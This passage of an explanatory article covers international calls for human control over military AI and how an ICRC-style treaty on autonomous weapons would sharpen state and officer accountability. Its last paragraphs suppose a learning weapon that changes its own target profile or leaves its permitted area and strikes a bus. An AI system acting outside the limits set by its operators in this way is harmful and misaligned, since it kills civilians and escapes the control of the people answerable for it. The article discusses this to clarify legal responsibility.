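Other leaders spoke about human control that month, in more general terms. Two days after the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. In August, he and the ICRC's president had jointly appealed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep it "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific claim, reported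 by Voice of America, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this. Even if they did agree, an officer who launches a munition and then leaves it unsupervised would meet that requirement.

### What a treaty would change

The kind of protocol the ICRC wants would make the duties of people and states much more precise. At present, after a strike on a family's truck, investigators have to ask whether the officer did everything feasible and whether the expected harm was excessive. Under the protocol, they could ask whether the target was military by nature, whether the weapon had left its permitted area, and whether it could change its own target profile. These are mostly questions of fact, so a state would find it harder to answer them by simply calling its conduct "appropriate".

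Sassòli assumes that people can keep a weapon from doing what its creators do not want. A treaty cannot make that true, but it can forbid states to use a weapon until they have shown that it is true of that weapon. If engineers could not keep a learning weapon within its limits, the state could not lawfully use it.

None of the main proposals in Geneva would impose duties on the weapon itself. If a weapon learned to mistake buses for troop carriers and struck a bus, the state would be in breach for fielding a weapon that could change its targets, and the officer who launched it might be too.
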